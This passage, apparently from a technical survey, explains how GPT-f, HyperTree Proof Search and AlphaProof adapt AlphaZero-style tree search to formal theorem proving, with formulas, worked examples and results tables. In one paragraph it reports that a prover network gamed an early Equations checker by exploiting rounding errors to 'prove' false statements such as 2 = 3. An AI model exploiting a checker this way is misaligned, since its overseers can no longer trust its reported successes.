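PUCT would leave X much sooner. Its bonus for X is proportional to 0.6 / (1 + n), where n is the number of visits to X, while its bonus for Y is proportional to 0.1 until Y is first visited. If X and Y have equal estimated values, PUCT selects Y after at most six simulations through X. If the value function gives the states beneath X low scores, backup lowers X's average and PUCT switches to Y even earlier.

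A good value function would help best-first search here too, by giving low scores to the states in the chain. But it scores each state separately, so if ten descendants of a state turn out to be hopeless, the eleventh keeps its score. MCTS would by then send fewer simulations to the whole branch. GPT-f also samples tactics for a goal only once per search. If the 32 samples don't include the tactic the proof needs, the search can't draw more, because the goal has already left the queue.

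In practice, these provers get much of their exploration from restarting the search. Random sampling makes each search different, so a second attempt may draw Y's continuation early or miss X altogether. With four searches per theorem, doubling GPT-f's limit from 128 to 256 expansions raised its validation score only from 47.21% to 47.29%, while doubling the number of searches to eight raised it to 51.26%. BFS-Prover runs thousands of searches with only two tactics per expansion, settings that Xin and colleagues chose to make the searches differ as much as possible. But GPT-f begins every search with an empty tree, so it can spend all 32 attempts on the same dead end.

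## How did HyperTree Proof Search adapt Monte Carlo tree search to proofs?

In a game, each simulation of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) follows a single line of moves. A proof can split into several subgoals, and the prover must prove all of them. HyperTree Proof Search (HTPS), from 2022, therefore extends each simulation into every subgoal at once. In four earlier systems that combined MCTS with theorem proving, each simulation still followed one path.

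### Four earlier attempts

Färber, Kaliszyk and Urban (2016), in *Monte Carlo Connection Prover*, described what they believed was the first use of MCTS in theorem proving. Their prover worked in first-order logic and applied a small set of fixed inference rules instead of tactics. Random playouts almost never end in a finished proof, so the prover scored the state where a playout stopped, using the share of subgoals still open and statistics from earlier proofs. The guided search proved 64 benchmark problems, while an unguided version proved 49 and a conventional search with the same kind of rules proved 84.

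*Holophrasm* (Whalen, 2016) treats Metamath proofs as a tree of OR and AND nodes and guides the search with neural networks. At an OR node, it follows the child with the best score. At an AND node, it enters the unproved subgoal that looks least promising. It proved 14% of its test theorems.

Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, went back to first-order logic and added a training loop like AlphaZero's. Their prover, rlCoP, learned a policy and a value function from its own searches, but used decision trees for both instead of a neural network. It solved 1,624 of 3,252 unseen problems, while a conventional prover with the same limit on inference steps solved 1,143. rlCoP selected steps with the older UCT rule instead of PUCT. UCT's exploration bonus shrinks with the square root of a step's visit count, while PUCT's shrinks roughly with the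 count itself. The researchers tried both and got practically the same results.

*TacticToe* (Gauthier, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2018) applied MCTS to the tactics of the proof assistant HOL4. It has no neural network either, and ranks tactics by how closely the current goal resembles goals in human-written proofs where those tactics worked. With 60 seconds per theorem on one CPU, it proved 66.4% of the 7,164 theorems in HOL4's standard library. When a tactic leaves several goals, TacticToe works on the first unsolved one and leaves the rest for later.

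### Why HTPS enters every subgoal

Holophrasm's search resembles a two-player game in which the prover picks a tactic and an imaginary opponent replies with the hardest subgoal. Lample and colleagues object that this can neglect a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible to prove. Suppose a tactic leaves two subgoals with estimated values of 0.9 and 0.3, and the first is unprovable. A search that always picks the subgoal with the lower value will work on the second, perhaps for hundreds of simulations, and may even prove it before it becomes clear that the tactic was useless.

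HTPS avoids this by exploring both subgoals. Exploring every reply would take far too much computation in chess, where the opponent usually has dozens, but most tactics leave only one or two subgoals.

Lample and colleagues describe the resulting structure as a hypergraph. Each tactic is a hyperedge because it joins one goal to a set of subgoals, whereas an ordinary edge joins only two nodes. A hyperedge does the same job as an AND node. A tactic that finishes a goal leads to the empty set. A complete proof is a hypertree, a part of the hypergraph without cycles that starts at the theorem and ends in empty sets on every branch.

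HTPS needs independent goals, but in Lean the subgoals may share an undecided value, such as the m in 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5. It looks for such dependencies and splits the proof state only where there are none. Kripner and colleagues, whose LeanTree software also splits proof states, credit Lample and colleagues with recognising that splitting lets the prover reuse work on a goal and explore several goals in parallel.

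### One simulation

An HTPS simulation has the same three phases as one of AlphaZero's:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the theorem, a rule such as PUCT picks one tactic. The simulation enters all of that tactic's subgoals, picks one tactic for each, and continues until every branch ends at a goal that is already solved or that the search has not yet expanded. The result is a partial proof, and solving its open leaves would complete it.
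2. **Expansion.** The policy samples tactics for every unexpanded leaf, the proof assistant runs them, and the search adds the valid ones together with their subgoals. A goal is solved if one of its tactics finishes it or leads only to solved goals. A goal is invalid if every sampled tactic fails or leads to an invalid goal. The search removes tactics that lead to invalid goals, so later simulations can't waste time on them.
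3. **Backup.** A solved leaf has the value 1 and an invalid leaf has the value 0. For any other leaf, the value function estimates the probability that the search can prove it. The value of a goal further up is the product of the values of its subgoals under the selected tactic. For each goal g and selected tactic t in the partial proof, the search adds 1 to the visit count N(g,t) and adds the goal's value to a running total W(g,t). The average Q(g,t) = W(g,t) / N(g,t) then feeds into the next selection.

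The product is the probability of proving all the subgoals if they are independent, which Lample and colleagues assume for simplicity. It can be low when there are many open leaves, even if each is likely to be provable. For example, ten leaves at 0.9 each give a product of 0.35. Färber and colleagues had also tried a product of provability estimates, and a single bad estimate often reduced the score to 0.

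The product takes into account only the work that remains. If a partial proof has one open leaf with a value of 0.9, its value is 0.9 whether that leaf is two or twenty tactics deep. GPT-f's cumulative log-probability, by contrast, falls with every tactic. (HTPS can also apply a depth penalty during backup, and it varies the size of this penalty from one search to the next.)

### A worked example

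Lample and colleagues illustrate their method with the theorem that n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k. A search for its proof could go as follows, with invented numbers and an exploration constant of c = 1.

The root has two tactics. The first swaps n and k on the left-hand side and has one visit, from a simulation that returned 0.2. The second, `induction k`, starts a proof by induction and has no visits yet.

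| Tactic | N | Q | P | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap n and k | 1 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| `induction k` | 0 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

HTPS gives an untried tactic a Q of 0.5, the midpoint of the 0-to-1 scale it uses for values. This corresponds to 0 on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1.

PUCT selects `induction k`, which leaves two subgoals. The base case is n + 0 ≤ m + 0. In the induction step, the prover may assume n + k ≤ m + k and has to show n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1. The search hasn't expanded either subgoal, so both are leaves of the partial proof.

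The search now expands both subgoals. For the base case, the policy proposes `simp`, which removes the zeros and leaves n ≤ m. For the induction step, it proposes a rewriting tactic that cancels the 1 on each side and leaves n + k ≤ m + k. Neither subgoal is solved yet, so the value function estimates 0.9 for the base case and 0.6 for the induction step. Backup multiplies these to get 0.54. For `induction k`, N rises from 0 to 1 and W from 0 to 0.54, so Q is now 0.54.

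With two visits at the root, the next scores are 0.62 for the swap and 0.75 for `induction k`. The second simulation therefore chooses `induction k` again, follows the tactic in each of its two subgoals, and reaches an unexpanded goal in each branch, n ≤ m and n + k ≤ m + k. The first is the theorem's hypothesis and the second is the induction hypothesis, so `exact` closes both. This solves the base case and the induction step, which proves the theorem.

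The second simulation made progress in both branches. A search limited to one path per simulation would have needed a third simulation to do the same. If the first simulation had already solved the base case, the base case would have counted as 1 in the product, and the second simulation would have worked only on the induction step.

HTPS selects several partial proofs before it expands any of them, because a GPU can process many goals together. To avoid selecting the same partial proof each time, it adds a "virtual" visit to every tactic it has just selected and removes these visits during backup. After the first simulation above, one virtual visit would lower the Q of `induction k` from 0.54 to 0.27, making the other tactic more likely to be selected next.

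### Two rules for choosing tactics

Lample and colleagues also tried an alternative to PUCT called the regularised policy. It looks for new probabilities y(t) for the tactics at a goal that maximise

Σ Q(g,t) y(t) − c · √C / (C + k) · KL(P, y)

Here C is the total number of visits at the goal, k is the number of tactics, P is the policy's probabilities, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term favours tactics with high values, and the second penalises moving away from the policy, with a weight that falls as visits accumulate. With eight tactics and c = 1, the weight is 0.18 after eight visits, 0.09 after 100 and 0.01 after 10,000.

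The regularised policy differs from PUCT mainly in that its penalty depends only on the total number of visits, not on each tactic's own count. PUCT did better on Metamath and Lean, while the regularised policy did better on Equations, a simplified environment that the researchers built.

### Repeated goals and cycles

Different sequences of tactics often lead to the same goal. HTPS can store that goal as a single node, so the sequences share its statistics, and a proof of the goal found through one sequence also counts for the others. When two tactics lead from a goal to the same subgoals, the search keeps only one of them, such as the one that runs faster in Lean.

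Shared nodes make circular arguments possible. In the earlier example of P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P, the tactic `revert h` undoes `intro h`, so a simulation that followed both would return to the original theorem as a subgoal. When a simulation reaches a tactic that completes a cycle, HTPS deletes the tactic from the hypergraph, cancels the simulation's virtual visits, and restarts the simulation from the root.

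Deleting circular tactics can remove valid proofs, as Lample and colleagues acknowledge. If a simulation reaches goal Y through goal X, a tactic that leads from Y back to X is circular. But another route might reach Y without passing through X, and a proof along that route might need the tactic. The researchers still preferred deletion to backing up a low value, because one bad tactic would then have lowered the averages of all the goals above it.

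### What the network learns from a search

One neural network provides both the policy and the value function, as in AlphaZero, but HTPS uses different training data for each.

AlphaZero trains its policy to reproduce the visit proportions, whereas HTPS trains its policy only on tactics that belong to a proof, preferably the smallest proof in the hypergraph. "Smallest" means the fewest steps in Metamath and Equations, but the least computing time in Lean, because counting steps would favour powerful but slow tactics such as `simp`. After three days of training, HTPS had solved 50.4% of the miniF2F validation problems with the time criterion and 47.5% with the step criterion. The time criterion also cut the share of tactics that timed out by 40%.

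AlphaZero trains its value function on the results of finished games. Most goals in a proof search have no such result, because the search neither proves them nor marks them invalid. GPT-f labelled all of these as unproved. HTPS sets the target to 1 for a solved goal and 0 for an invalid one. For other goals with enough visits, it uses the Q-value of the tactic that the selection rule ranks highest, so a promising but unfinished goal might have a target of 0.7 instead of 0. One drawback is that these intermediate targets consist partly of the value function's own earlier estimates. A target of 0 can also be wrong, because "invalid" only means that all the sampled tactics failed.

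### Training while the searches run

HTPS searches and trains at the same time, whereas expert iteration alternates between the two. A controller assigns theorems to many provers, which send training examples from each finished search to separate trainer machines that update the network. The provers fetch the latest network every few minutes. The main Lean experiment used 200 provers and 32 trainers.

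Updating the network more often gave better results. On Equations, Lample and colleagues compared updates every five minutes, every hour and every six hours, and the network learned fastest with five-minute updates. On Metamath, a network without updates levelled off after solving 66% of the validation theorems, while the updated one passed 74% within seven days. Both made the same number of attempts, so the difference didn't come from one having more chances to get lucky.

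The controller also chose new search settings at random for each attempt. A search could sample 8, 16, 32 or 48 tactics per goal, with a budget of 1,000 to 10,000 expansions and an exploration constant between 0.01 and 100. No single setting suits every theorem, because a shallow proof with a rare tactic needs a wide search and a long proof needs a deep one. On Equations, the random settings raised the share of solved problems from 73.8% to 78.1%. On Metamath, they raised it from 56.2% to 57.4% on the test set but lowered it from 69.8% to 68.6% on the validation set.

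### Results in 2022

On Metamath, the researchers held out 1,000 validation and 1,000 test theorems. A network trained only on human proofs solved 61.2% of the test theorems when HTPS ran 32 searches on each. Online training raised this to 72.4%. The paper's headline figure of 82.6% is the share of validation theorems the system eventually solved. Online training included the statements of those theorems, though not their proofs, so the test figure is the better guide to performance on new theorems.

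In Lean, HTPS solved 41.0% of the miniF2F test problems with 64 searches per problem, compared with 36.6% for GPT-f, a difference of about 11 of the 244 problems. The version that scored 41.0% had practised on the miniF2F validation problems. Another version, trained on the same exercises as GPT-f, reached 38.9% after one day and 40.6% after seven. The one-day version took about 230 GPU-days to train, and GPT-f about 2,000. One of the IMO proofs that HTPS found relied on a mistake in the formal statement, which used subtraction on natural numbers. In Lean, this subtraction gives 0 when the true result is negative, which made the problem easier than the original.

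These were the best published results on both benchmarks at the time. Three years later, BFS-Prover scored far higher on miniF2F with plain best-first search.

The Equations environment tests how well the method handles unfamiliar problems. Its goals are equalities and inequalities between expressions, and its 219 rules are elementary, such as A + B = B + A. Even (x − y) − (x + y) + 2y = 0 takes 22 steps to prove. The network was first trained on randomly generated theorems, then by trying to prove 160 textbook-style identities without being given their proofs. It solved 91.3% of these identities, whereas a network without this online training never exceeded 36% in about as many attempts. The system's first proof of sin(2π + x) = sin(x) had 353 steps, and it later found one with 69.

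In an early version of Equations, the environment checked numerical expressions approximately, and the network also learned to exploit the rounding errors. To prove 2 = 3, it applied the exponential function and a minus sign to both sides until the computer rounded both to 0. Tricks like this let it prove any statement, and its success rate rose to 100%. The researchers then limited the numerical check to rational numbers, which a computer can evaluate exactly.

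### Which parts of HTPS made the difference?

Lample and colleagues tested several choices of training data for the policy. The Metamath columns show the share of theorems solved within eight searches, and the Equations column shows the share of identities solved at any point in training.

| Training data for the policy | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics the search favoured at often-visited goals | 51.6% | 54.4% | 37.5% |
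| All proofs of the theorem | 57.4% | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| Smallest proofs of the theorem | 68.6% | 57.4% | 71.3% |
| Smallest proofs of every solved goal | 65.0% | 58.8% | 78.1% |

The method in the first row is the closest to AlphaZero's, and it did worst, falling below even the network trained only on human proofs, which solved 61.0% of the validation theorems and 55.8% of the test theorems with eight searches. A likely reason is that in Go some move is always worth imitating, even in a lost position, while many of the goals in a proof search are not part of any proof. The most visited tactic at such a goal may be the one that wasted the most time. The differences are much smaller on the test theorems, so most of the benefit in Metamath was on theorems that the system had practised on.

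A second set of experiments changed the value function. In the "None" setting, every unsolved leaf had the value 0.5, so only the policy and the visit statistics guided the search.

| Value function | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 52.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-f's targets (1 if solved, otherwise 0) | 67.6% | 57.4% | 63.1% |
| HTPS's targets | 68.6% | 57.4% | 78.1% |

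A learned value function raised the score on the Metamath test set by about five points, whichever targets it was trained on. On Equations, training it on GPT-f's targets gave worse results than using no value function. Proofs there are long, so a search leaves many provable goals unfinished, and GPT-f's target of 0 is wrong for all of them. Kaliszyk and colleagues had also found that a learned value function helps. On a smaller set of 2,003 problems, rlCoP solved 1,235 with a learned policy and value function, and at most 1,087 when a simple formula based on the number of open goals replaced the learned value.

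None of these experiments replaced the hypertree search with best-first search while keeping the same network. The comparison with GPT-f doesn't isolate the effect of the search method either, because the two systems differ in several ways. Even without online training, HTPS proved 61.2% of its Metamath test theorems, while GPT-f proved 56.2% of its own, both with 32 searches per theorem. But HTPS allowed 10,000 expansions per search, compared with 256 for GPT-f. HTPS also used a different network, which was trained on the source text of mathematical papers before any formal proofs. Doubling GPT-f's expansion limit had barely improved its results, so a higher limit alone might not have helped it much. HTPS may make better use of a high limit, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm that.

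Pierre and colleagues ran a fairer test in 2023, trying several search algorithms with Holophrasm's networks on the same 200 theorems. Their adaptation of HTPS solved fewer theorems than the searches that followed one path, because expanding every subgoal took a lot of time. With PUCT and single paths, Holophrasm solved 136 theorems with one minute per theorem. The HTPS version improved the most as the time limit rose, with a jump between two and four minutes. The test was small and used short time limits and networks from 2016, so it is weak evidence of how HTPS performs with a modern policy and hours of computing time.

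Several later provers have kept parts of the design. *Nazrin* (2026) credits HTPS with pioneering the product of subgoal values. The prover in *Aristotle* (2025) runs MCTS with progressive widening on a hypertree of Lean states. *Reap* (2026) describes a search with AND and OR nodes that runs inside Lean, so users can call it like any other tactic. Reap's values, like AlphaProof's, estimate how much work a proof still needs rather than the probability of success.

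## What did AlphaProof keep from AlphaZero and what did it change?

AlphaProof estimates how many tactics a proof will take, whereas HTPS estimates the probability of proving the goal. Several of AlphaProof's other departures from AlphaZero follow from this choice. Thomas Hubert, Julian Schrittwieser and David Silver worked on both AlphaZero and AlphaProof. In the AlphaProof paper, Hubert and colleagues describe the search as an adaptation of those in AlphaZero and Sampled MuZero. Its formulas look much like AlphaZero's, but the constants are very different, and calculations with them show that the search behaves differently too.

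### One network that writes tactics

Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof has a single network with a policy output and a value output. The network is a 3-billion-parameter transformer, the kind of network used in language models. Its encoder takes the proof state as input, in the form Lean prints it, and its decoder uses the encoder's output to generate six tactics in parallel. The value is also computed from the encoder's output, so it doesn't depend on which tactics the decoder generates.

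AlphaZero's policy assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of moves, while AlphaProof's policy can generate any text. AlphaProof's value output is a probability distribution over 64 bins, much like the value function of Polu and colleagues, which used eleven.

### Counting tactics instead of winning chances

Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so a value of −8 means that the network expects a proof eight tactics long. Values on this scale would swamp PUCT's exploration bonus. MuZero's remedy, rescaling by the highest and lowest values seen so far, can give the same state a different score later in the search. AlphaProof uses a fixed conversion:

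Q = γ^(−V−1)

Here γ is 0.99, and V is the estimated value of taking a particular tactic, including the −1 for the tactic itself. A tactic that finishes the proof has V = −1, which gives Q = 1. A tactic with 21 steps left has a Q of about 0.82, and one with 101 steps left has a Q of about 0.37. A single step changes Q more near the end of a proof. Going from one step left to two lowers Q by 0.01, while going from 100 to 101 lowers it by less than 0.004.

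The reward counts every tactic equally, however much of the proof it completes. For example, the paper's supplement includes AlphaProof's proof of a 2020 IMO problem, which asks to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1, where a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and the four numbers add up to 1. The proof has two tactics, so it gets the same reward as a proof made of two trivial steps. The first tactic applies the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means from Lean's library and contains five small proofs of its own. The second calls `nlinarith` with that inequality and the expansions of four cubes.

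AlphaProof and *Reap* both subtract one unit of reward for each tactic, which encourages a prover to pack more work into each one. *Reap* measured the effect on 151 problems that its model could solve both before and after reinforcement learning. The average proof shrank from 21.7 tactics to 5.2, but the median tactic grew from 19 characters to 66, and the median time to run one in Lean rose from 12 to 43 milliseconds. Some of the reduction therefore came from putting more work into each tactic, although *Reap* also reports that the model made better use of intermediate claims. Lample and colleagues had avoided this incentive in Lean by choosing the proofs that took the least computing time.

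### A much weaker exploration bonus

AlphaProof selects the tactic with the highest score under a rule that still has AlphaZero's form:

Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √N(s) / (1 + n(s,a))

The symbols are the same as before, except that π(a|s) now stands for the policy's probability. AlphaZero uses that probability directly, but AlphaProof first raises it to the power 1/τ. In Hubert and colleagues' published settings, τ is 200.

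That exponent removes nearly all of the differences between the policy's probabilities. Take one tactic with a log-probability of −2, or about 14%, and another with −20, or about two in a billion. If the search had visited both equally often, AlphaZero's formula would give the first a bonus about 66 million times as large as the second's. In AlphaProof's formula, the first bonus would be only about 9% larger. The policy therefore influences the search mainly through which tactics it samples. A tactic with a log-probability of −20 will almost never be among the six that the search considers, but if it is, its bonus will be nearly as large as a likely tactic's with the same number of visits.

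The factor c(s) controls how much the bonus counts overall. It grows with the number of visits according to

c(s) = c_init + log((N(s) + c_base + 1) / c_base)

AlphaZero's exploration factor starts at 1.25 and barely changes during a search of 800 simulations. AlphaProof sets c_init = 0.001 and c_base = 3,200, so its factor is about 0.03 after 100 visits, 0.22 after 800 and 0.81 after 4,000. Exploration is therefore very weak at first and becomes stronger as the search goes on.

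AlphaProof also penalizes untried tactics. It gives each one the network's value for the current state minus 32, as if choosing it would add 32 steps to the proof. Suppose the network predicts nine more tactics at some state, and the first tactic tried there matches that estimate, with V = −9 and Q = 0.92. The untried tactics have V = −41 and Q = 0.67, so the bonus has to make up the difference of 0.25. With six tactics whose priors are equal and add up to 1, as Reap's priors do, the search would need close to 300 visits to the state before it tried a second tactic. (If AlphaProof doesn't scale its priors to add up to 1, it would need about 90.) In the chess example with three moves, AlphaZero tried the last move on its twelfth simulation.

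AlphaProof begins by following one line of tactics deep into the tree. It switches to another line sooner if the first line's value falls, which happens when the line makes no progress, because each tactic subtracts 1. For example, suppose the network's estimate at the start of a line is −9. If it still predicts nine more tactics after ten have been applied, backup returns −19 to the starting state. In AlphaZero, the length of a line doesn't directly affect its value, because a win in 60 moves is worth as much as a win in 20.

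### Six tactics, and sometimes six more

When a simulation reaches a new state, AlphaProof samples six tactics from the policy and runs all of them in Lean. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026), which applies a related search to the security-protocol prover Tamarin, contrasts this with AlphaZero, which expands only one child of a position at a time. AlphaZero can delay expanding the other children because the rules of chess already determine which moves are legal, whereas AlphaProof has to run a tactic to check whether it works.

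AlphaProof discards tactics that fail or use the placeholder `sorry`. It also checks the partial proof after every tactic, temporarily closing any open goals, to avoid accepting incorrect steps as the Lean REPL sometimes did. All this means that a step in Lean takes much more computation than a move on a board. To save time, the team compiled frequently used tactics such as `linarith` to C code, which made some of them six times faster, and put a time limit on every tactic.

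Several of the six tactics often lead to the same state. AlphaProof merges them, ignoring differences in the names and order of identical hypotheses, and keeps the tactic with the lowest penalty, which depends on its length and running time. This slightly favors short, fast tactics, which the reward doesn't do. The Tamarin prover merges equal states wherever they occur in the search. Usually 2–5% of its nodes are shared, but for some protocols as many as 25% are.

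Merging and the flattened prior together discard some information that Sampled MuZero retains. Suppose the six samples for the goal Q ∧ P contain `constructor` three times, `simp [h]` twice and `revert h` once. Sampled MuZero would set the priors to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the shares of the draws. In AlphaProof, each tactic survives once, and the three priors are nearly equal. Reap flattens its probabilities almost as much, with a temperature of 150, but adds up the weights of repeated draws. For Reap, `constructor` would therefore still have more weight than `simp [h]`. (It would discard `revert h`, which leads back to a state already on the current path.)

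Six tactics is a narrow choice for a hard theorem. AlphaProof can widen it later through progressive sampling, its version of progressive widening. Whenever a simulation passes through a state, the search compares the number of batches b it has already sampled there with the state's visits N, and samples six more tactics if

b ≤ C · N^α

with C = 0.01 and α = 0.6. The rule concentrates new tactics on states that the search keeps coming back to.

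With the published settings, few states receive a second batch of tactics. The first batch brings b to 1, so N^0.6 must reach 100 before a second is drawn, which takes about 2,150 visits. A third batch takes about 6,840 visits and a fourth about 13,440. In a search of 4,000 simulations, the size the team used to track AlphaProof's progress on benchmarks, the root gets a second batch, and so can a state deeper in the tree if more than half of the simulations pass through it. All other states are limited to their first six tactics. Reap uses the same rule with C = 0.05 and draws a second batch after about 150 visits. At Reap's full budget of 8,192 simulations, the root can receive up to 12 batches, compared with three under AlphaProof's settings.

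### Which subgoal first?

If a tactic leaves several independent subgoals, AlphaProof adds an AND node and gives each subgoal its own child state. HTPS would enter all of the subgoals in one simulation. AlphaProof goes back to the approach of Holophrasm and enters one of them, preferring the unproved subgoal that looks hardest. To do this, it replaces Q in the selection rule with 1 − Q, so the subgoal with the smallest Q comes out on top. (The paper also describes that subgoal as having the "largest" V, but V is negative here, and the hardest subgoal has the lowest.)

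Theorem proving has no opponent, but an AND node in AlphaProof's search has much the same effect as one. AlphaZero's search switches sides after each move and looks for the reply that is worst for the player who just moved. At an AND node, AlphaProof's search similarly looks for the subgoal that is worst for the prover.

Lample and colleagues had objected to Holophrasm's rule because the search could neglect a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible. AlphaProof reduces this risk with a much larger exploration bonus at AND nodes, where all subgoals have equal priors and an extra factor multiplies the bonus by 64. Take two subgoals with values of −4 and −15. If the values stay the same and neither subgoal is solved, the rule would divide the visits roughly as follows:

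| Visits to the AND node | Subgoal at −15 | Subgoal at −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 100 | 62 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 546 | 454 |

The search gives the harder subgoal most of the early visits, but after a few hundred visits the split is close to even. A subgoal that looks easy but turns out to be hard to prove will therefore soon get many visits.

During backup, the AND node passes up the minimum of its subgoals' values, which is −15 here. The tactic that created the subgoals adds another −1, so its value is −16. This matches what AlphaProof's network learns to predict, which is the number of tactics in the longest branch of the proof. Hubert and colleagues considered adding up the branches, which they call the more natural choice, but preferred the minimum because it encourages the prover to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty. If 12 tactics remain after a split, the splitting tactic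 has a value of −7 when they are divided six and six, and −12 when they are divided 11 and one. With a sum, both values would be −13.

The minimum doesn't depend on the number of subgoals, so a tactic that leaves ten subgoals of six steps each also gets −7. HTPS instead multiplies the subgoals' probabilities, so a tactic's value falls with every additional subgoal.

Taking the minimum also means that one large network error can reach the root, a danger that AlphaZero avoided by averaging. At an AND node in AlphaProof, a single estimate that is far too pessimistic determines the value of the whole node, however good the other estimates are. The selection rule limits the damage because it sends the next simulations to that subgoal, which replaces the first estimate with better evidence. A minimum is harder to avoid in proofs than in chess, because a proof fails if even one subgoal is impossible.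 *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* also uses running averages at OR nodes and the minimum at AND nodes.

### Eighty million starting positions

AlphaZero started from random weights, which works in chess because even random moves eventually finish a game and produce a result to learn from. Random text is almost never a valid tactic, so AlphaProof needed to learn from human work first. Its team trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 pairs of states and tactics from the human-written proofs in mathlib. The second stage taught it Lean's syntax and gave it an initial estimate of how long proofs are.

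AlphaProof also needed theorems stated in Lean. Mathematicians have written far more problems in ordinary language, so the team trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate them into Lean, a task known as auto-formalisation. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements by translating each problem in many different ways. The collection also included about 3,500 statements formalised by people.

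The translator learned partly from the prover. Experts had formalised about 2,500 problems by hand, and the team later had the translator attempt problems that already had a correct formal version. AlphaProof, running with little compute, then tried to prove that each translation was equivalent to the correct version. Translations it proved equivalent went into the translator's training data, which eventually grew to about 70,000 examples. As in expert iteration, the translator trained on its own successful outputs, selected here using proofs checked by Lean.

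The translations were often wrong. Shortly before the 2024 Olympiad, the translator correctly translated 60% of 50 test problems from past IMOs on the first attempt, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. A mistranslated problem is still a precise mathematical statement, though, so AlphaProof can train on it.

Making the 80 million statements took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the roughly 80,000 then used to train AlphaProof on them. AlphaZero didn't need this step because the rules of the game gave it a single starting position.

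### Prove it or refute it

An auto-formalised statement can be false because of a translation error or because it contains a wrong answer. For "find all n" problems, the team gathered plausible answers and inserted them during translation. A search for a proof of a false statement can only run out of time, so for each attempt in the main training, AlphaProof chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to prove or disprove the statement.

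AlphaProof disproves a statement by proving its negation, and it has a special tactic for switching to the negated goal. Take the false claim that n² ≥ 2n for every natural number n. After `intro n`, the goal is n² ≥ 2n for an arbitrary n. The tactic moves n and any other hypotheses back into the goal before negating it, so the new goal is to find some n with n² < 2n, and n = 1 works. Without that step, the negated goal would be n² < 2n for an arbitrary n, which doesn't hold either. The search then works as it does for any other theorem, and the same network learns from the result.

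In chess, one player's loss is the other's win, so AlphaZero's self-play keeps producing wins to learn from. AlphaProof gets a similar supply of successes by trying to disprove statements as well as prove them. Nearly every statement has either a proof or a disproof, so with enough skill the prover can learn from nearly all of them, including badly translated ones. During training, the share of statements that AlphaProof could neither prove nor disprove fell steadily. Disproving also helped at the 2024 Olympiad, where AlphaProof refuted wrong candidate answers before it looked for full proofs.

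### Choosing what to practise

In self-play, the opponent keeps the games at about the right difficulty. AlphaProof uses a program called the matchmaker for this purpose. The matchmaker chooses which statement to attempt next and how long to search. It gives full weight to statements that AlphaProof has tried fewer than eight times or solves only some of the time. The weight drops to a tenth if AlphaProof still can't solve a statement after eight attempts, and to a thousandth after 12 proofs in a row. The matchmaker never selects a statement again once AlphaProof has disproved it.

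AlphaProof's first search on a statement gets 250 simulations, and each recent failure raises the next budget by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000. This works out to about 880 simulations after eight failures, and the budget reaches the limit after 27. AlphaZero used 800 simulations for every move in training.

### Learning only from success

AlphaProof trains only on searches that end in a proof or a disproof, which changes what its policy and value function learn. AlphaZero's policy learns to match the visit proportions at the root, while AlphaProof's policy learns to predict the tactic used in the finished proof. Experiments with HTPS compared both kinds of policy training data, and the version closest to AlphaZero's did worst. AlphaZero's value function learns from wins, draws and losses, while AlphaProof's value function learns only from states on a successful path, to predict the number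 of tactics in the longest remaining branch.

The value function is therefore never trained on dead ends, a weakness it shares with the step predictor in LeanProgress. HTPS, by contrast, assigned a target of 0 to goals where every sampled tactic failed. AlphaProof's search has to compensate by penalizing each further tactic in a line that never finishes. The training objective also gives the value function's errors only a thousandth of the weight of the policy's, while Reap gives them between 5% and 30%.

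Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof uses human proofs throughout its main training, with 10% of the examples coming from mathlib and 90% from its own recent proofs and disproofs. It stores up to 60 million state–tactic pairs from these proofs and disproofs. The training loop otherwise closely resembles AlphaZero's. Many searches run in parallel with the latest network and send their results to a central learner, which keeps updating that network. The scale is also similar, with AlphaProof training for about a million steps and AlphaZero for 700,000, both on batches of 4,096 examples.

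### The same results with less search

Hubert and colleagues tested versions of AlphaProof from different stages of the main training on formal-imo, giving each a range of search budgets. Later versions needed far fewer simulations to reach a given score. The final version solved about 30% of the problems with 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that score even with vastly more search.

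A search of 300 simulations is small. It samples at most 1,800 tactics, fewer than the 2,048 that GPT-f could sample in a single search on the easier miniF2F. In training, AlphaProof uses only slightly fewer simulations, 250, when it first tries to prove a new statement.

As in AlphaZero, the network has learned from the results of earlier searches. The comparison can't show how much the policy and the value function each contributed, since they improved together. Because the prior counts for little during selection, a better policy must have helped mostly by putting a useful tactic among the six it samples, which the search then needed the value function to identify.

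### Kept, altered or dropped

| Component | AlphaZero | AlphaProof | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | One network for policy and value | The same, with a policy that writes text | Kept |
| Rules | Exact simulation of the game | Exact simulation in Lean, at a much higher cost per step | Kept |
| Training loop | Search produces data, the network learns from it and guides the next search | The same | Kept |
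| Selection | PUCT, with a strong influence from the policy | PUCT, with nearly equal priors and little early exploration | Altered |
| Moves considered | Every legal move | Six sampled tactics, with more at heavily visited states | Altered |
| Meaning of the value | Expected result, from −1 to +1 | Expected number of tactics left, as a negative number | Altered |
| Backup | Average, with the sign reversed for the opponent | Cost of 1 per tactic, with the minimum at AND nodes | Altered |
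| Starting positions | One per game | About 80 million formal statements | Altered |
| Policy target | Visit proportions at the root | Tactics from finished proofs and disproofs | Altered |
| Value target | Result of the game | Length of the longest remaining branch | Altered |
| Starting weights | Random | Trained on code, mathematical text and human proofs | Dropped |
| Opponent | An equally strong copy of itself | None; the matchmaker controls the difficulty | Dropped |
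| Learning from defeats | Every game counts, won or lost | Failed searches are discarded | Dropped |
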